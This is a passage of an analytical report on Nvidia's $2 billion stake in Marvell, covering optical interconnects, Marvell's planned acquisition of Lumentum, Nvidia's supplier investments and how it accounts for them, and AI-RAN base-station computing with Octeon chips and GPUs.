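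Photonic Fabric uses electro-absorption modulators and tolerates heat well. Fibre Systems explains that a customer can therefore stack it directly above or below a processor that gives off several kilowatts. Most other optical parts have to sit at the processor's edge, where they compete with memory for space.

Dave Lazovsky, Celestial's chief executive, told analysts that customers need scale-up network links with a delay of less than 200 nanoseconds, a quarter or a fifth of today's power consumption, and a cost of five to eight cents per gigabit per second at each end. At that price, a 16-terabit chiplet would cost about $800 to $1,280. Lazovsky said Photonic Fabric meets these requirements, but customers have yet to use it at scale.

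One large hyperscaler has chosen Photonic Fabric for its next generation of XPUs. The technology's first big user will therefore be a company building an alternative to Nvidia's GPUs, which makes it less clear that Nvidia invested to get the technology. Nvidia might still want access to it because of that competition. If Photonic Fabric lets hyperscalers connect far more XPUs than a copper NVLink rack can hold, Nvidia would lose one of its main selling points.

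Marvell's purchase of Polariton, announced in the spring, is less relevant to NVLink. Polariton makes modulators that squeeze light against a metal surface, and it has shown that they can respond up to ten times as fast as ordinary silicon ones. Murphy said Marvell would use them first in links between buildings and between data centres. Marvell is also working with the startup Mojo Vision to explore links that use thousands of tiny LEDs instead of lasers. Marvell evidently doesn't know which technology will win, and Murphy told investors that several would probably share the market.

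### How much scale-up optics earn

Marvell's scale-up optical sales are still mostly forecasts. When it agreed to buy Celestial, Marvell expected meaningful revenue from the company to begin in the second half of fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028. It forecast an annualized rate of $500 million, or $125 million a quarter, by the fourth quarter of that year, and $1 billion by the fourth quarter of fiscal 2029. Its forecast of about $150 million for all of fiscal 2028 therefore left only about $25 million for the first three quarters.

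In May, Murphy said scale-up optics would bring in more than double that $150 million. The earlier figure covered only Celestial, while the new one also included other co-packaged and near-packaged projects. This is progress, but $300 million would be less than 2% of the $16.5 billion in total revenue Marvell was then forecasting for the year.

Marvell's established optical products matter far more to the company for now. Murphy raised his growth forecast for interconnect in fiscal 2027 from 50% to more than 70%. Interconnect had made up roughly half of Marvell's $6.1 billion in data centre revenue the year before, so growth of 70% would take it to about $5.2 billion.

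Celestial's former owners also have a large financial stake in the scale-up forecasts. They earn a third of their additional shares if Celestial's total revenue reaches $500 million by the end of fiscal 2029, and all of the shares if it reaches $2 billion. If sales grew steadily at the rate Marvell first predicted, total revenue would be a little under $1 billion.

### What Nvidia had, and what the March agreement adds

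Nvidia had already entered silicon photonics without Marvell. In March 2025, a year before the investment, it announced two lines of switches with co-packaged optics, Quantum-X Photonics for InfiniBand and Spectrum-X Photonics for Ethernet. Nvidia developed the switches, which use micro-ring modulators, with the chip manufacturer TSMC. Its partners for lasers and other optical parts included Lumentum and Coherent. Nvidia claimed that the design was 3.5 times as power efficient as plug-in modules and needed a quarter as many lasers.

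Those switches belong to the scale-out network. An optical NVLink is harder to build, because each chip sends several times as much data and some of the optics would have to sit beside the GPU or XPU. Marvell could help, since it has worked on all three kinds of modulator and makes the drivers and TIAs that each kind needs. It also works with TSMC on the manufacturing platform that Nvidia uses, which should make it easier to combine Marvell's and Nvidia's designs.

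The March announcement committed the companies to very little of this, since it named no optical product, date or purchase. Murphy was more specific in May, when he described the optical work as an extension of Marvell's role as a supplier to Nvidia and said he expected silicon photonics to be "a key enabler of scale up networking". The companies have still not said whether the resulting parts will go into Nvidia's own GPUs or only into XPUs, or whether Marvell can sell the same parts to Nvidia's competitors.

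Murphy listed optics first among the three parts of the partnership, but the joint press release had listed NVLink Fusion first. His order is therefore better evidence of Marvell's priorities than of Nvidia's.

Nvidia's agreement with Lumentum earlier that month was much more obviously about securing parts. It included multi-year purchase commitments and rights to future production capacity, according to 金融界's *AI光互连赛道迎来史诗级整合！1150亿美元超级并购获英伟达(NVDA.US)黄仁勋背书* (2026), a Chinese report. Nvidia and Marvell disclosed no such terms, which is odd if optical parts were the main thing Nvidia wanted from Marvell.

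A reasonable explanation is that Lumentum makes lasers in its own factories, which take years to expand, so a customer has good reason to reserve capacity, while Marvell depends on foundries. In September 2026, for example, Marvell signed a multi-year agreement with GlobalFoundries, which is expanding its Vermont production of the silicon-germanium chips used in optical links. Nvidia may have wanted Marvell's engineers more than any particular quantity of its products, but it could probably have hired them for a joint project without buying shares. The optical explanation therefore accounts for Nvidia's choice of Marvell as a partner better than it accounts for the $2 billion investment.

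### Marvell's agreement to buy Lumentum

On 2 November 2026 Marvell agreed to buy Lumentum, a much larger step into optics than any it had taken before. Lumentum makes lasers, plug-in modules and optical circuit switches, which redirect light from one fibre to another without turning it into an electrical signal. Marvell and Lumentum (2026) valued Lumentum at $115 billion, including debt. By the value of Lumentum's shares, the deal was the largest takeover of 2026 and the largest ever in technology apart from the merger of SpaceX and xAI, according to *Marvell to buy Nvidia-backed Lumentum in a $115bn all-stock deal* (Dina, 2026).

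Lumentum's shareholders will receive 4.5 Marvell shares for each Lumentum share, and no cash. At the closing prices on 28 October, just before news of the talks leaked, this was worth about $1,132 per Lumentum share, 23.9% above Lumentum's share price. Lumentum's shareholders would own about a third of the combined company.

Murphy will remain chairman and chief executive. Lumentum's chief executive, Michael Hurlston, and two of its other directors will join Marvell's board, which has seven members. Semiconductor Today's *Marvell to acquire Lumentum for $115bn, expanding total addressable market to $550bn* reports that the companies expect to save more than $1 billion a year. They also expect the purchase to increase Marvell's earnings per share, excluding some acquisition costs, within a year of closing.

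The companies say the merger will let them design the electrical and optical parts of a link together, rather than fitting one company's laser to another's chip. They had already worked together on a demonstration in 2025, and at a trade show in March 2026 they connected Marvell's optical products to Lumentum's circuit switch, as Marvell (2026) announced two weeks before Nvidia's investment. Lumentum is also a large customer of Marvell's, according to Murphy.

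Both groups of shareholders and several governments have to approve the deal. In November the companies expected to complete it in the first half of 2028. A caption in trend.at's *Marvell stellt dank KI-Boom starken Umsatz in Aussicht* (2026), an Austrian report on Marvell's December results, gives the end of 2027, so Marvell may have become more optimistic. If one company backed out, Lumentum would in certain cases owe Marvell $2.9 billion, or Marvell would owe Lumentum $5.8 billion. Marvell would also have to pay $3.2 billion if regulators blocked the deal or it missed its final deadline.

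### What the merger means for Nvidia

*輝達兩家公司都有投資 邁威爾千億美元併Lumentum 黃仁勳事前表態了* (黃, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Murphy and Hurlston each phoned Huang before the announcement to ask what he thought, and that he supported the merger. Hurlston then said publicly that Nvidia had reacted very positively and that the combined company could supply it with more products sooner. He had an obvious interest in presenting a major customer and shareholder as happy.

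金融界 went further and wrote that Nvidia was pushing its important suppliers to consolidate. There is little evidence for this, since Huang seems only to have approved a plan that the two companies brought to him. Their talks began in the summer, months after Nvidia invested in both. The merger therefore does not show that Nvidia planned to combine them when it bought Marvell shares in March.

Analysts at the research firm Counterpoint thought Marvell's acquisition of Lumentum was, on balance, bad for Nvidia. A Korean article, *마벨, '엔비디아 픽' 루멘텀 154조원에 인수…AI 레이저 공급망 재편* (권, 2026), quotes one of them, Michael Kanellos, calling it a bitter outcome for Nvidia. Marvell, which helps hyperscalers replace Nvidia's GPUs, would now also own one of Nvidia's main laser suppliers. Kanellos expected Nvidia to avoid criticising the deal in public but to buy more from other suppliers, most likely Coherent.

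Kanellos's argument is convincing because lasers are scarce. Lumentum has sold everything it can make until early 2029, and new indium phosphide factories take years to build. The merger can't quickly change that, so faster deliveries to Nvidia would have to come from better joint design rather than more lasers. Nvidia's purchase agreement with Lumentum should protect it for some time. After that, Nvidia would have to negotiate with a company whose other large customers want the same lasers for their own XPUs.

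The deal also makes it somewhat more plausible, in hindsight, that Nvidia invested mainly for optical connections. If optical NVLink arrives on schedule, Nvidia will own a stake in and already be working with a company that makes nearly every active part of the link. In March, Marvell still had to get its lasers from other companies.

### Whether Marvell is paying too much

Marvell offered 33 times the profit that analysts expect Lumentum to earn over the coming year (Hsiao, *Marvell pays up for Lumentum, 33 times forward earnings, to match Broadcom*, 2026). Marvell's shares fell more than 10% and Lumentum's 15% after the announcement, according to Reuters figures in *Marvell Makes US$115 Billion Bet on Lumentum and AI Optics* (Optics & Photonics News, 2026).

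The promised savings would not justify the price on their own. At the prices of 28 October, Marvell was offering about $102.5 billion for Lumentum's shares, almost $20 billion more than their market value of about $83 billion. Savings of $1 billion a year would take about 20 years to cover that premium, even before tax and interest.

The share of the company that Marvell's owners are giving up leads to a similar conclusion. Marvell was worth roughly $221 billion on the same date, so Lumentum accounted for about 27% of the two companies' combined value, but Lumentum's shareholders are to receive about 33% of the combined company.

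Marvell's supporters can answer that Lumentum's quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year to over $1 billion by August, and that it has no trouble finding buyers for its lasers. Broadcom, Marvell's main rival, already makes its own lasers. Gareth Owen of Counterpoint said that by buying lasers, a key part it lacked, Marvell was betting on both copper and co-packaged optics. His colleague Neil Shah said Marvell had bought secure access to something its competitors need. That access may be worth a large premium if lasers remain scarce, but competitors are also building factories, and a shortage in 2026 may end before the deal closes.

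The fixed ratio of shares adds a different problem. Such agreements sometimes include a collar, a clause that adjusts the ratio when the buyer's share price moves a long way. This one has none, as Ehsan (2026), in *Marvell's $115 Billion Deal Has Lost More Than a Third*, explains, so the value of the offer has fallen with Marvell's shares:

| Date in 2026 | Marvell's share price | Value of 4.5 shares |
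|---|---|---|
| 28 October, before the leak | $251.56 | $1,132 |
| 30 October, last close before the announcement | $196.40 | $884 |
| 4 November | $159.80 | $719 |
| 2 December, morning trading | $143.90 | $648 |

Lumentum's shares had been trading at $913.95 before the leak, so in December the offer was worth 29% less than the company's market value before the leak. Marvell's shareholders would still give up a third of the combined company, which matters more to them than the offer's dollar value. But the lower value makes Lumentum's shareholders more likely to vote against the deal or ask for better terms. On 4 November Lumentum's shares closed at $626.75, almost 13% below the value of the offer, which suggests that investors already had doubts.

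Ehsan blames part of the fall in Marvell's shares on the merger, because they fell almost 19% in the days after the announcement, while a broad fund of chip shares fell only 11%. But Coherent, which was not part of the merger, fell as much as Marvell, so investors may have been turning against optical companies in general.

Marvell's business has not suffered so far. On 1 December it reported record quarterly revenue of $3.155 billion, up 52% from a year earlier, and a 75% rise in data centre revenue, according to 金融界's *迈威尔科技(MRVL.US)Q3营收超31亿美元创历史新高 数据中心业务收入同比大增75%* (2026). It forecast about $3.9 billion for the following quarter, above the $3.75 billion analysts had expected. Its shares still slipped 1.5% in late trading that evening.

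Regulators could change the terms of the merger or stop it. While lasers are in short supply, a combined company might be able to raise prices or favour its own products, so competition authorities in the United States and China are likely to examine the merger closely. Until they decide, Nvidia has to deal with Marvell and Lumentum as separate suppliers.

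## The case that Nvidia is using its cash to bind suppliers

The Marvell investment resembles six others Nvidia announced between September 2025 and September 2026. All seven companies supply Nvidia or make products that work with its chips, and Nvidia agreed to invest a total of $17.5 billion in them. Burke saw the Marvell deal as a continuation of Nvidia's $4 billion investments in Lumentum and Coherent a few weeks earlier. If he is right, the $2 billion may have less to do with custom chips or optics than with how Nvidia treats the companies it depends on.

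### Seven investments in a year

| Company | Announced | Amount | What Nvidia agreed to buy | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | September 2025 | $5 billion | Common shares | Intel builds CPUs that connect to NVLink |
| Nokia | October 2025 | $1 billion | New ordinary shares | Joint work on AI-RAN |
| Synopsys | December 2025 | $2 billion | Common shares | Joint work on chip design and engineering software |
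| Lumentum | March 2026 | $2 billion | Shares | Purchase commitments and rights to future capacity |
| Coherent | March 2026 | $2 billion | Shares | Access to future laser capacity |
| Marvell | 31 March 2026 | $2 billion | Convertible preferred stock | NVLink Fusion, optics and AI-RAN, with no disclosed purchase commitment or capacity right |
| MediaTek | Around the end of August 2026 | $3.5 billion | Convertible bonds | MediaTek adopts NVLink Fusion for several product lines |

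The type of security affected how quickly Nvidia could close each deal. Nvidia announced the Intel purchase in September 2025 but could not complete it until December, after US antitrust authorities had reviewed it. The Marvell purchase closed the day it was announced because Nvidia took preferred stock that carried no right to vote for directors.

The type of security also affects how much Nvidia could lose. A convertible bond is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. If MediaTek's share price halved, Nvidia could keep the bonds and collect its $3.5 billion when they fell due, provided MediaTek could pay. Nvidia's Marvell stock is the riskier investment because it carries no right to repayment. The stake is also too small to give Nvidia any real control.

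### What Nvidia got for its money

Nvidia's agreements with the laser makers Lumentum and Coherent both gave it access to future capacity for advanced laser components, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s US$2B Marvell Deal*. Lumentum also received multi-year purchase commitments. Coherent probably did too, since Nvidia invested the same amount in both companies at about the same time.

A purchase commitment protects the supplier. Demand could collapse while a laser maker spends three years building a factory, but the commitment gives it at least one certain buyer. A capacity right protects the customer by preventing the supplier from selling the factory's output to somebody else.

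Marvell (2026) mentioned neither kind of term when it announced Nvidia's investment. A capacity right would be worth less with Marvell anyway, because it can only pass on capacity it has reserved from foundries. Marvell has not said which customers its $870 million in manufacturing deposits are meant to serve.

Nvidia's deal with MediaTek is the closest match for the Marvell deal. Both companies are chip design companies that help hyperscalers replace Nvidia's GPUs. Both joined NVLink Fusion in May 2025 and received Nvidia's money more than ten months later, when they expanded the partnership. MediaTek's expansion goes beyond data centres to cars and AI systems that run locally. Tom's Hardware described the investment as a hedge that would let Nvidia earn something from custom accelerators even when it lost the GPU sale.

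IEEE ComSoc's *Nvidia’s $2 billion investment in Marvell* points out that NVLink Fusion members do not normally receive an investment this large. The article interprets it as a sign that Nvidia was particularly confident in Marvell's products and would put more effort into the partnership. Another possibility is that Nvidia thought Marvell and MediaTek were more likely than other members to strengthen a rival network, and was willing to pay for their loyalty.

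"Binding suppliers" therefore describes the Lumentum and Coherent deals well. With Marvell and MediaTek, Nvidia seems to have paid mainly to get its technology adopted, although Marvell is also a supplier.

### Why it could be a sensible strategy

Nvidia has to order parts much further ahead than it used to. Its supply commitments, the amounts it has agreed to pay suppliers in future, were $119 billion on 26 April 2026, and it expected to pay 80% of that by the end of January 2027. Three months later the total was $279 billion, with two-thirds due after January 2027, according to Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026). The total had reached $390 billion by its November results, as reported in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

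A company in that position has good reason to care whether its suppliers can afford to expand, and it can help them at little cost. Nvidia's operations generated $50.3 billion in cash during the quarter of the Marvell deal, and the $2 billion investment was 4% of that. Nvidia spent ten times as much on share buybacks in the same quarter.

A shortage could cost much more. Nvidia's revenue that quarter was $81.6 billion, or about $0.9 billion a day, so a missing part that held up every shipment for three days would delay more revenue than Nvidia invested in Marvell. No single Marvell chip is likely to hold up every shipment. But a rack missing one optical part is unfinished even if it has all its GPUs, so the lack of a cheap part can delay the sale of a much more expensive system.

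Shares also give Nvidia some protection against higher prices. Suppose it owns 3% of a laser maker whose price increase costs Nvidia an extra $100 million a year. Ignoring tax, Nvidia's share of the extra profit is only $3 million a year. But if investors expect the higher prices to last and value the laser maker at 33 times its annual profit, as Marvell's offer valued Lumentum, its market value rises by $3.3 billion. Nvidia's stake then gains $99 million, which nearly covers one year of the increase.

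Marvell had plenty of cash, so the money does less to explain why it agreed to the deal. Nvidia's endorsement may have been worth more. Marvell was worth roughly $80 billion at Nvidia's purchase price, and its shares rose by about a fifth after the announcement, adding around $16 billion to its value. Even if Nvidia was responsible for only half of that rise, Marvell's shareholders gained four times the amount Nvidia invested. Such an endorsement costs Nvidia almost nothing, and a supplier that has benefited from one may hope for another.

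The main weakness of this argument is that contracts are a better way to secure supply, and Nvidia already uses them. It secured its existing supply commitments through contracts with suppliers, and says these commitments are mostly for memory and manufacturing facilities. If it wanted to be sure of Marvell's optical DSPs, it could have signed a purchase agreement and kept the $2 billion. Marvell has the cash whatever it does next, and no disclosed term obliges it to favour Nvidia.

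Some of Nvidia's supply agreements allow it to cancel or reschedule before it places a firm order, so suppliers can't count on all of the $279 billion. In November, Elon Musk claimed that many of Huang's supply deals were "a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”*). He gave no evidence, and the size of the commitments in Nvidia's filings suggests that most of its important supply is under contract.

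If personal ties did matter, Nvidia would have had reason to want a more durable link to Marvell. Huang resigned on 12 November and was back as chief executive by 25 November, according to CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* (2026). Nvidia owned its Marvell stock throughout, but the stake carries no vote for directors, so it would have been a poor substitute for a good relationship with Murphy.

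### Whether this is circular financing

Critics of Nvidia's investments often call them circular financing. In the simplest version, Nvidia invests $1 billion in a cloud company, which spends the money on Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia then reports $1 billion in revenue. The GPUs may well earn back their cost, but the sale is weaker evidence of demand than a sale to a customer spending its own money.

Several of Nvidia's arrangements with its customers come close to this. Nvidia has promised to pay up to $36 billion for computing capacity from AI cloud companies that buy its hardware. Those companies can sell the capacity to others at a better price, which reduces what Nvidia owes. In August 2026 Nvidia also guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for an OpenAI affiliate at a data centre site in Ohio. In exchange, the site will use Nvidia's AI hardware almost exclusively.

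The criticism is fair in these cases, though how serious it is depends on whether the cloud companies find plenty of other customers. If they do, Nvidia will have done little more than lend them its credit. Otherwise, it will be paying to use chips it has already counted as sales.

Marvell doesn't fit this pattern, because Nvidia is mostly the buyer in their trade. It buys DSPs, drivers and TIAs from Marvell, which adds to Nvidia's costs rather than its revenue. There is no sign that Marvell buys GPUs in large numbers. Its big cash outlays in the months around the deal were for acquisitions, share buybacks and deposits for manufacturing capacity.

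The money could still return to Nvidia indirectly. If Marvell used Nvidia's cash to charge less for designing XPUs that connect to NVLink, more hyperscalers might choose them and buy Nvidia's chiplets and switches. Nvidia would then have funded some of the demand for its own products. Neither company has said that Marvell offers such a discount, and hyperscalers would still pay for their own racks.

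Critics could also argue that Nvidia's orders inflate Marvell's sales, and so the value of Nvidia's stake, but Nvidia would lose money by buying parts for that purpose. Suppose it bought $100 million of parts a year that it didn't need, Marvell kept 30% of that as profit, and investors valued that profit at a multiple of 30. Marvell's market value would rise by $900 million and Nvidia's 2.4% stake by about $22 million, much less than the $100 million Nvidia would spend in the first year alone.

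The charge fits Nokia better, because Nokia plans to build radio products around Nvidia's processors and could spend some of Nvidia's $1 billion investment on those processors.

A milder version of the criticism applies to Marvell. All these companies depend on spending by the same few hyperscalers, so Nvidia's stakes are likely to lose value when its own business is in trouble. That happened in the month to 20 November 2026, when Marvell's shares fell 49%, according to Moadel, and Nvidia's fell about 40%, according to Tangermann. Investors who bought Nvidia shares for exposure to AI spending got slightly more of it through Marvell.

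### Whether the stakes hurt Nvidia's rivals

Capacity rights are the most obvious way for Nvidia to disadvantage competitors. Lumentum is sold out until early 2029, so AMD and the hyperscalers can't buy any lasers it reserves for Nvidia. Whether competitors end up worse off depends on how much of Nvidia's money pays for additional production.

Suppose a laser maker produces 100 units a year and sells 40 to Nvidia and 60 to everyone else. Nvidia then reserves 80 units. If output stays at 100, the other buyers are left with 20. If Nvidia's investment lets the factory expand to 150, they get 70, up from 60. Rivals could therefore get fewer lasers until new factories open and more afterwards.

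Marvell raises a different concern because it works closely with companies trying to replace Nvidia's GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Why Nvidia just poured $2 billion into AI ASIC competitor Marvell* compared Marvell's client list to a directory of such companies. Marvell's engineers may know two years in advance how much memory a hyperscaler's next XPU will have and how it will connect to other chips, which would be very useful to Nvidia. A hyperscaler might also worry that Marvell would assign its best engineers to NVLink projects.

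Nvidia has no seat on Marvell's board, and the public terms of its shares give it no access to Marvell's customer projects. Sharing a customer's plans with Nvidia would also be very risky for Marvell, because hyperscalers can take their next chip to another design house. The investment does not seem to have deterred Google, at least, which expanded its work with Marvell four months later.

The number of Nvidia's investments may matter more to rivals than any single one. Nvidia now has a financial interest in Marvell and MediaTek, two of the four design houses that compete for most custom-chip work. The other two are Broadcom and Alchip. A hyperscaler that wanted a design house with no financial tie to Nvidia would have fewer to choose from and less bargaining power with them.

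### How Nvidia accounts for the stakes

Nvidia does not report the value of its Marvell stock separately. It groups its holdings in listed companies by how it values them. Level 1 covers holdings with their own quoted market price, and Level 2 covers those Nvidia values from the prices of similar securities or other market data. The Marvell preferred stock belongs in Level 2 because it is not traded but converts into common shares that are.

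| Nvidia's holdings in listed companies | 25 January 2026 | 26 April 2026 | 26 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | $17.7 billion | $29.9 billion | $36.9 billion |
| Level 2 | None | $9.2 billion | $10.8 billion |
| **Total** | **$17.7 billion** | **$39.1 billion** | **$47.7 billion** |
| Under short-term restrictions on sale | $10.5 billion | $27.4 billion | $36.9 billion |
| Under restrictions through December 2027 | $4.8 billion | $8.9 billion | $5.0 billion |

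The total rose by $21.4 billion between January and April. Rising share prices accounted for $13.4 billion of that, and new purchases accounted for the other $8 billion or so. The investments in Marvell, Lumentum and Coherent would make up $6 billion of those purchases.

Nvidia's stake in Marvell was worth $6.1 billion in late June and $5.1 billion in late August. If its value in the July figures was between the two, it made up about half of the $10.8 billion in Level 2. The rest consisted of other convertible preferred stock and warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price.

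Sale restrictions covered most of Nvidia's listed holdings. Nvidia may well have accepted one on its Marvell stock too, which would explain why it sold none when the price tripled. It could equally have kept the stock by choice.

Supplier stakes are a small part of what Nvidia invests. It spent $42.4 billion on shares in the six months to 26 July, up from $1.2 billion in the same period a year earlier. Its stakes in Marvell, Lumentum and Coherent made up 14% of the $42.4 billion. Most of the money went into private companies, and Nvidia had committed another $25 billion to AI model makers, infrastructure financiers and other private firms. It also borrowed $25 billion in June, so it is no longer investing only spare cash.

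Changes in the value of the stakes count towards Nvidia's net income, even when it sells none of them. In the quarter to 26 April, gains on shares came to $15.9 billion, or 23% of its profit before tax. This can make net income misleading. In the following quarter, operating income, which excludes the gains, rose 19%, but net income rose only 2%, largely because the gains were smaller.

Nvidia also publishes an adjusted profit that leaves out these gains and some other items:

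| Quarter ending | Reported earnings per share | Adjusted earnings per share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 April 2026 | $2.39 | $1.87 | $0.52 |
| 26 July 2026 | $2.46 | $2.22 | $0.24 |
| 25 October 2026 | $2.70 | $2.68 | $0.02 |

By the third of these quarters, the stakes added very little to Nvidia's profit, yet it still earned $65.3 billion. Investments inflated its profits in the spring but don't explain the growth since then.

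Nvidia may instead record a loss on the stake next quarter, because Marvell's shares fell from about $251.56 on 28 October to $143.90 on 2 December. If they were still at the lower price when Nvidia's quarter ended in January, the loss would be roughly $2.3 billion (21.8 million shares × $107.66), although the stake would still be worth more than Nvidia paid for it.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates company accounts, is examining Nvidia's accounting. Neither Reuters nor *The New York Times* could establish which issues the SEC is looking at, according to Dina's *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (2026). Press reports have focused on a change in how Nvidia breaks down its revenue by country, and none has linked the inquiry to Nvidia's stakes in suppliers. The inquiry is at an early stage and could end without charges, according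 to The New Indian Express' *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026).

### What Nvidia would own after the merger

Nvidia has a stake in both Marvell and Lumentum, so their merger would combine two of its investments. Each Lumentum share becomes 4.5 Marvell shares. Assuming that Nvidia paid about $700 for each Lumentum share, it would hold:

- From Marvell: 21.8 million common shares, on an as-converted basis
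- From Lumentum: $2 billion ÷ $700 = 2.86 million shares, and 2.86 million × 4.5 = 12.9 million Marvell shares
- In total: about 35 million shares

Marvell's current shareholders, including Nvidia, have about 896 million shares on an as-converted basis and would own 67% of the combined company. That implies a total of about 1,337 million shares, of which Nvidia would own 2.6%. Nvidia's stake would be 2.8% at an assumed price of $600 per Lumentum share and 2.5% at $800.

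The Lumentum shares would therefore more than make up for the dilution of Nvidia's Marvell stake, which would otherwise shrink from 2.4% to about 1.6%. At Marvell's price on 2 December, the combined holding would be worth about $5 billion, compared with the $4 billion Nvidia invested. All of the gain would come from the original Marvell investment, because the merger terms valued each Lumentum share at $648 that day, about 7% less than the assumed purchase price.

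A stake of 2.6% would give Nvidia little say over who gets the combined company's lasers. Its existing purchase commitments and capacity rights with Lumentum should protect its supply better, for as long as they last. Nvidia has some influence over whether the merger happens, because it gave up its vote on Marvell's directors but kept its vote on other matters. Its 2.4% stake in Marvell could decide the outcome only if the other shareholders were almost evenly split.

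## Whether phone networks will run on Nvidia processors

According to Benzinga's transcript of the May results call, Murphy said Marvell would enhance its Octeon base station processors to work directly with Nvidia's GPUs, so that phone operators could run 5G and 6G radio work and AI applications on the same hardware. Whether operators will buy such machines depends on whether radio software needs a GPU and whether anyone will pay for AI computing at a base station, and operators disagree about both.

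### What a base station computes

When a phone sends data, the base station has to turn a radio wave back into data packets:

1. The radio unit, near the antennas, measures the wave millions of times a second and records the results as numbers.
2. A calculation called a Fourier transform splits the signal into thousands of narrow frequencies, each carrying some of the data.
3. The base station compares a known test pattern with what actually arrived, to estimate how buildings and movement distorted the signal. This is channel estimation.
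4. It combines the signals from all its antennas to separate phones that are transmitting at the same time.
5. It converts the result into bits and uses spare bits that the phone added to repair mistakes. This is forward error correction.
6. It asks for anything still missing, decides which phones can transmit next, and passes the packets on.

Engineers call the first five steps Layer 1. In a common arrangement described by RCR Wireless News, the radio unit does the most urgent part of Layer 1, and a "distributed unit" does the rest and the scheduling. A "central unit" handles the remaining work and can be farther away.

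Layer 1 needs special hardware mainly because of massive MIMO, in which a base station uses dozens of antennas to serve several phones on the same frequencies. A 5G channel 100 megahertz wide typically has 3,276 usable frequencies, and the base station processes each of them 28,000 times a second. Combining 64 antennas into 16 streams of data takes 64 × 16 = 1,024 multiplications each time, while a simpler radio with four antennas and four streams needs 16:

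- Massive MIMO: 3,276 × 28,000 × 1,024 = about 94 billion multiplications per second
- Four antennas: 3,276 × 28,000 × 16 = about 1.5 billion

That covers only step 4, for one channel in one direction. The base station also has very little time. Ericsson says AI software that sets how much data to pack into the signal has to produce a result within about 40 microseconds, so an operator can't run it in a distant data centre.

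### Who uses Octeon

Octeon Fusion chips handle Layer 1, and other Octeon chips handle packets and encryption. The Octeon 10 Fusion combines general-purpose Arm cores, signal-processing cores, fixed circuits for 5G and a small AI engine. Marvell says networks with Fusion processors connect more than half of the world's mobile subscribers. That figure probably includes many subscribers whose nearest base station uses another company's chips.

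Nokia and Samsung are the main customers for Marvell's radio access network (RAN) chips, according to IEEE ComSoc Techblog's *Marvell shrinking share of the RAN custom silicon market* (2026). Nokia's ReefShark chips are customised versions of Marvell's Octeon processors. Ericsson designs its own chips.

Both customers have been looking for alternatives. Samsung now mostly sells base station software that runs on ordinary server CPUs. Nokia began designing equipment around Nvidia's GPUs after Nvidia invested in it in October 2025. IEEE ComSoc reported in spring 2026 that Nokia's contract with Marvell runs until the mid-2030s, but Nokia has since stopped developing successors to ReefShark. The contract may therefore cover little more than existing designs, which would give Marvell a good reason to get Octeon used alongside Nvidia's GPUs.

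### Nvidia Aerial and the idea of sharing a GPU

Aerial is Nvidia's software for running Layer 1 on a GPU. Nvidia also designs computers for Aerial, called Aerial RAN Computers, which pair its Grace CPU with various GPUs. The software libraries are open source, but they use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform.

Supporters of AI-RAN hope to make money from it in two ways. AI could improve the radio processing, so that an operator carries more data on the spectrum it already owns. The operator could also sell the GPU's spare capacity. It has to buy enough hardware for the busiest hour, and much of that hardware is barely used at night. Unlike a custom radio chip, which can do little besides radio processing, a GPU can run AI models during those hours.

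*Are GPUs worth considering for 5G RAN?*, an ABI Research note (Mavrakis, 2025), provides figures for a rough estimate for one site. The GPU server in a trial by the Japanese operator SoftBank handled 20 cells, used up to 3 kilowatts, and cost about $60,000 to $65,000. A comparable Ericsson unit used 1.5 kilowatts and cost $5,000 to $10,000. Nvidia and SoftBank said the server could produce 25,000 tokens a second, or 90 million an hour, worth about $20.

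Suppose the radio work uses the server like this:

| Part of the day | Share used by radio | Spare server-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8 busy hours | 80% | 1.6 |
| 8 ordinary hours | 50% | 4.0 |
| 8 quiet hours | 20% | 6.4 |
| **Whole day** | **50%** | **12.0** |

Assume also that both machines last five years and run at full power, and that electricity costs $0.15 per kilowatt-hour:

- Extra purchase cost: ($62,500 − $7,500) ÷ 5 = $11,000 a year
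- Extra electricity: 1.5 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × $0.15 = about $2,000 a year
- Income if the operator sells every spare hour: 12 × 365 × $20 = $87,600 a year

The operator would recover the extra $13,000 by selling 650 server-hours a year at $20 each, about 15% of its spare hours. At $2 an hour, selling every spare hour would bring in only $8,760. The $20 price was based on Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, and customers would probably pay less for its output now. The estimate also leaves out software fees, extra cooling and the cost of finding customers.

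Timing is also a problem, because customers who need a nearby computer, such as factories with robots, are likely to be busiest when phone users are. Work that can wait until night can usually go to a large data centre instead, where computing is cheaper.

Nvidia and SoftBank were much more optimistic, estimating that 6,000 servers could earn $1 billion a year. At $20 an hour, the servers would earn $1.05 billion only if they all sold their full capacity around the clock, leaving no capacity for phone calls.

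### How Octeon and the GPU would divide the work

Neither company has published a breakdown of which tasks each of the two chips would handle. Murphy said only that they would work together on "a single software-defined computing platform".

The closest thing to documentation is a Nokia announcement that shows Marvell's chips and GPUs as alternatives. Nokia (2026) announced three kinds of AI-RAN hardware in July: a GPU card that plugs into its existing AirScale base stations, a standalone unit, and ordinary servers with GPUs. It said Marvell chips would also support the plug-in approach, but it did not describe a card with both a Marvell Octeon chip and a GPU.

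Octeon could keep doing Layer 1 while the GPU runs AI models. This would suit Marvell best, and would probably use less power because Octeon has circuits built for Layer 1. Alternatively, the GPU could take over Layer 1 and leave Octeon to handle packets and encryption. Marvell would then have a smaller role, which Nvidia's own BlueField processors could also fill.

The two companies might also design a new chip together. Light Reading, a telecoms news site, reported that Nvidia was developing a chip that uses less than 100 watts and sits inside 6G radio units, according to IEEE ComSoc Techblog's *Nvidia’s rumored new 6G AI-RAN*. Nvidia denied the report. ABI Research doubts that Nvidia will make a dedicated radio chip, which would go against the company's focus on software-defined platforms. It thinks a design combining Marvell's radio expertise with Nvidia's computing platform is more likely,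 though not soon.

### What the trials have found

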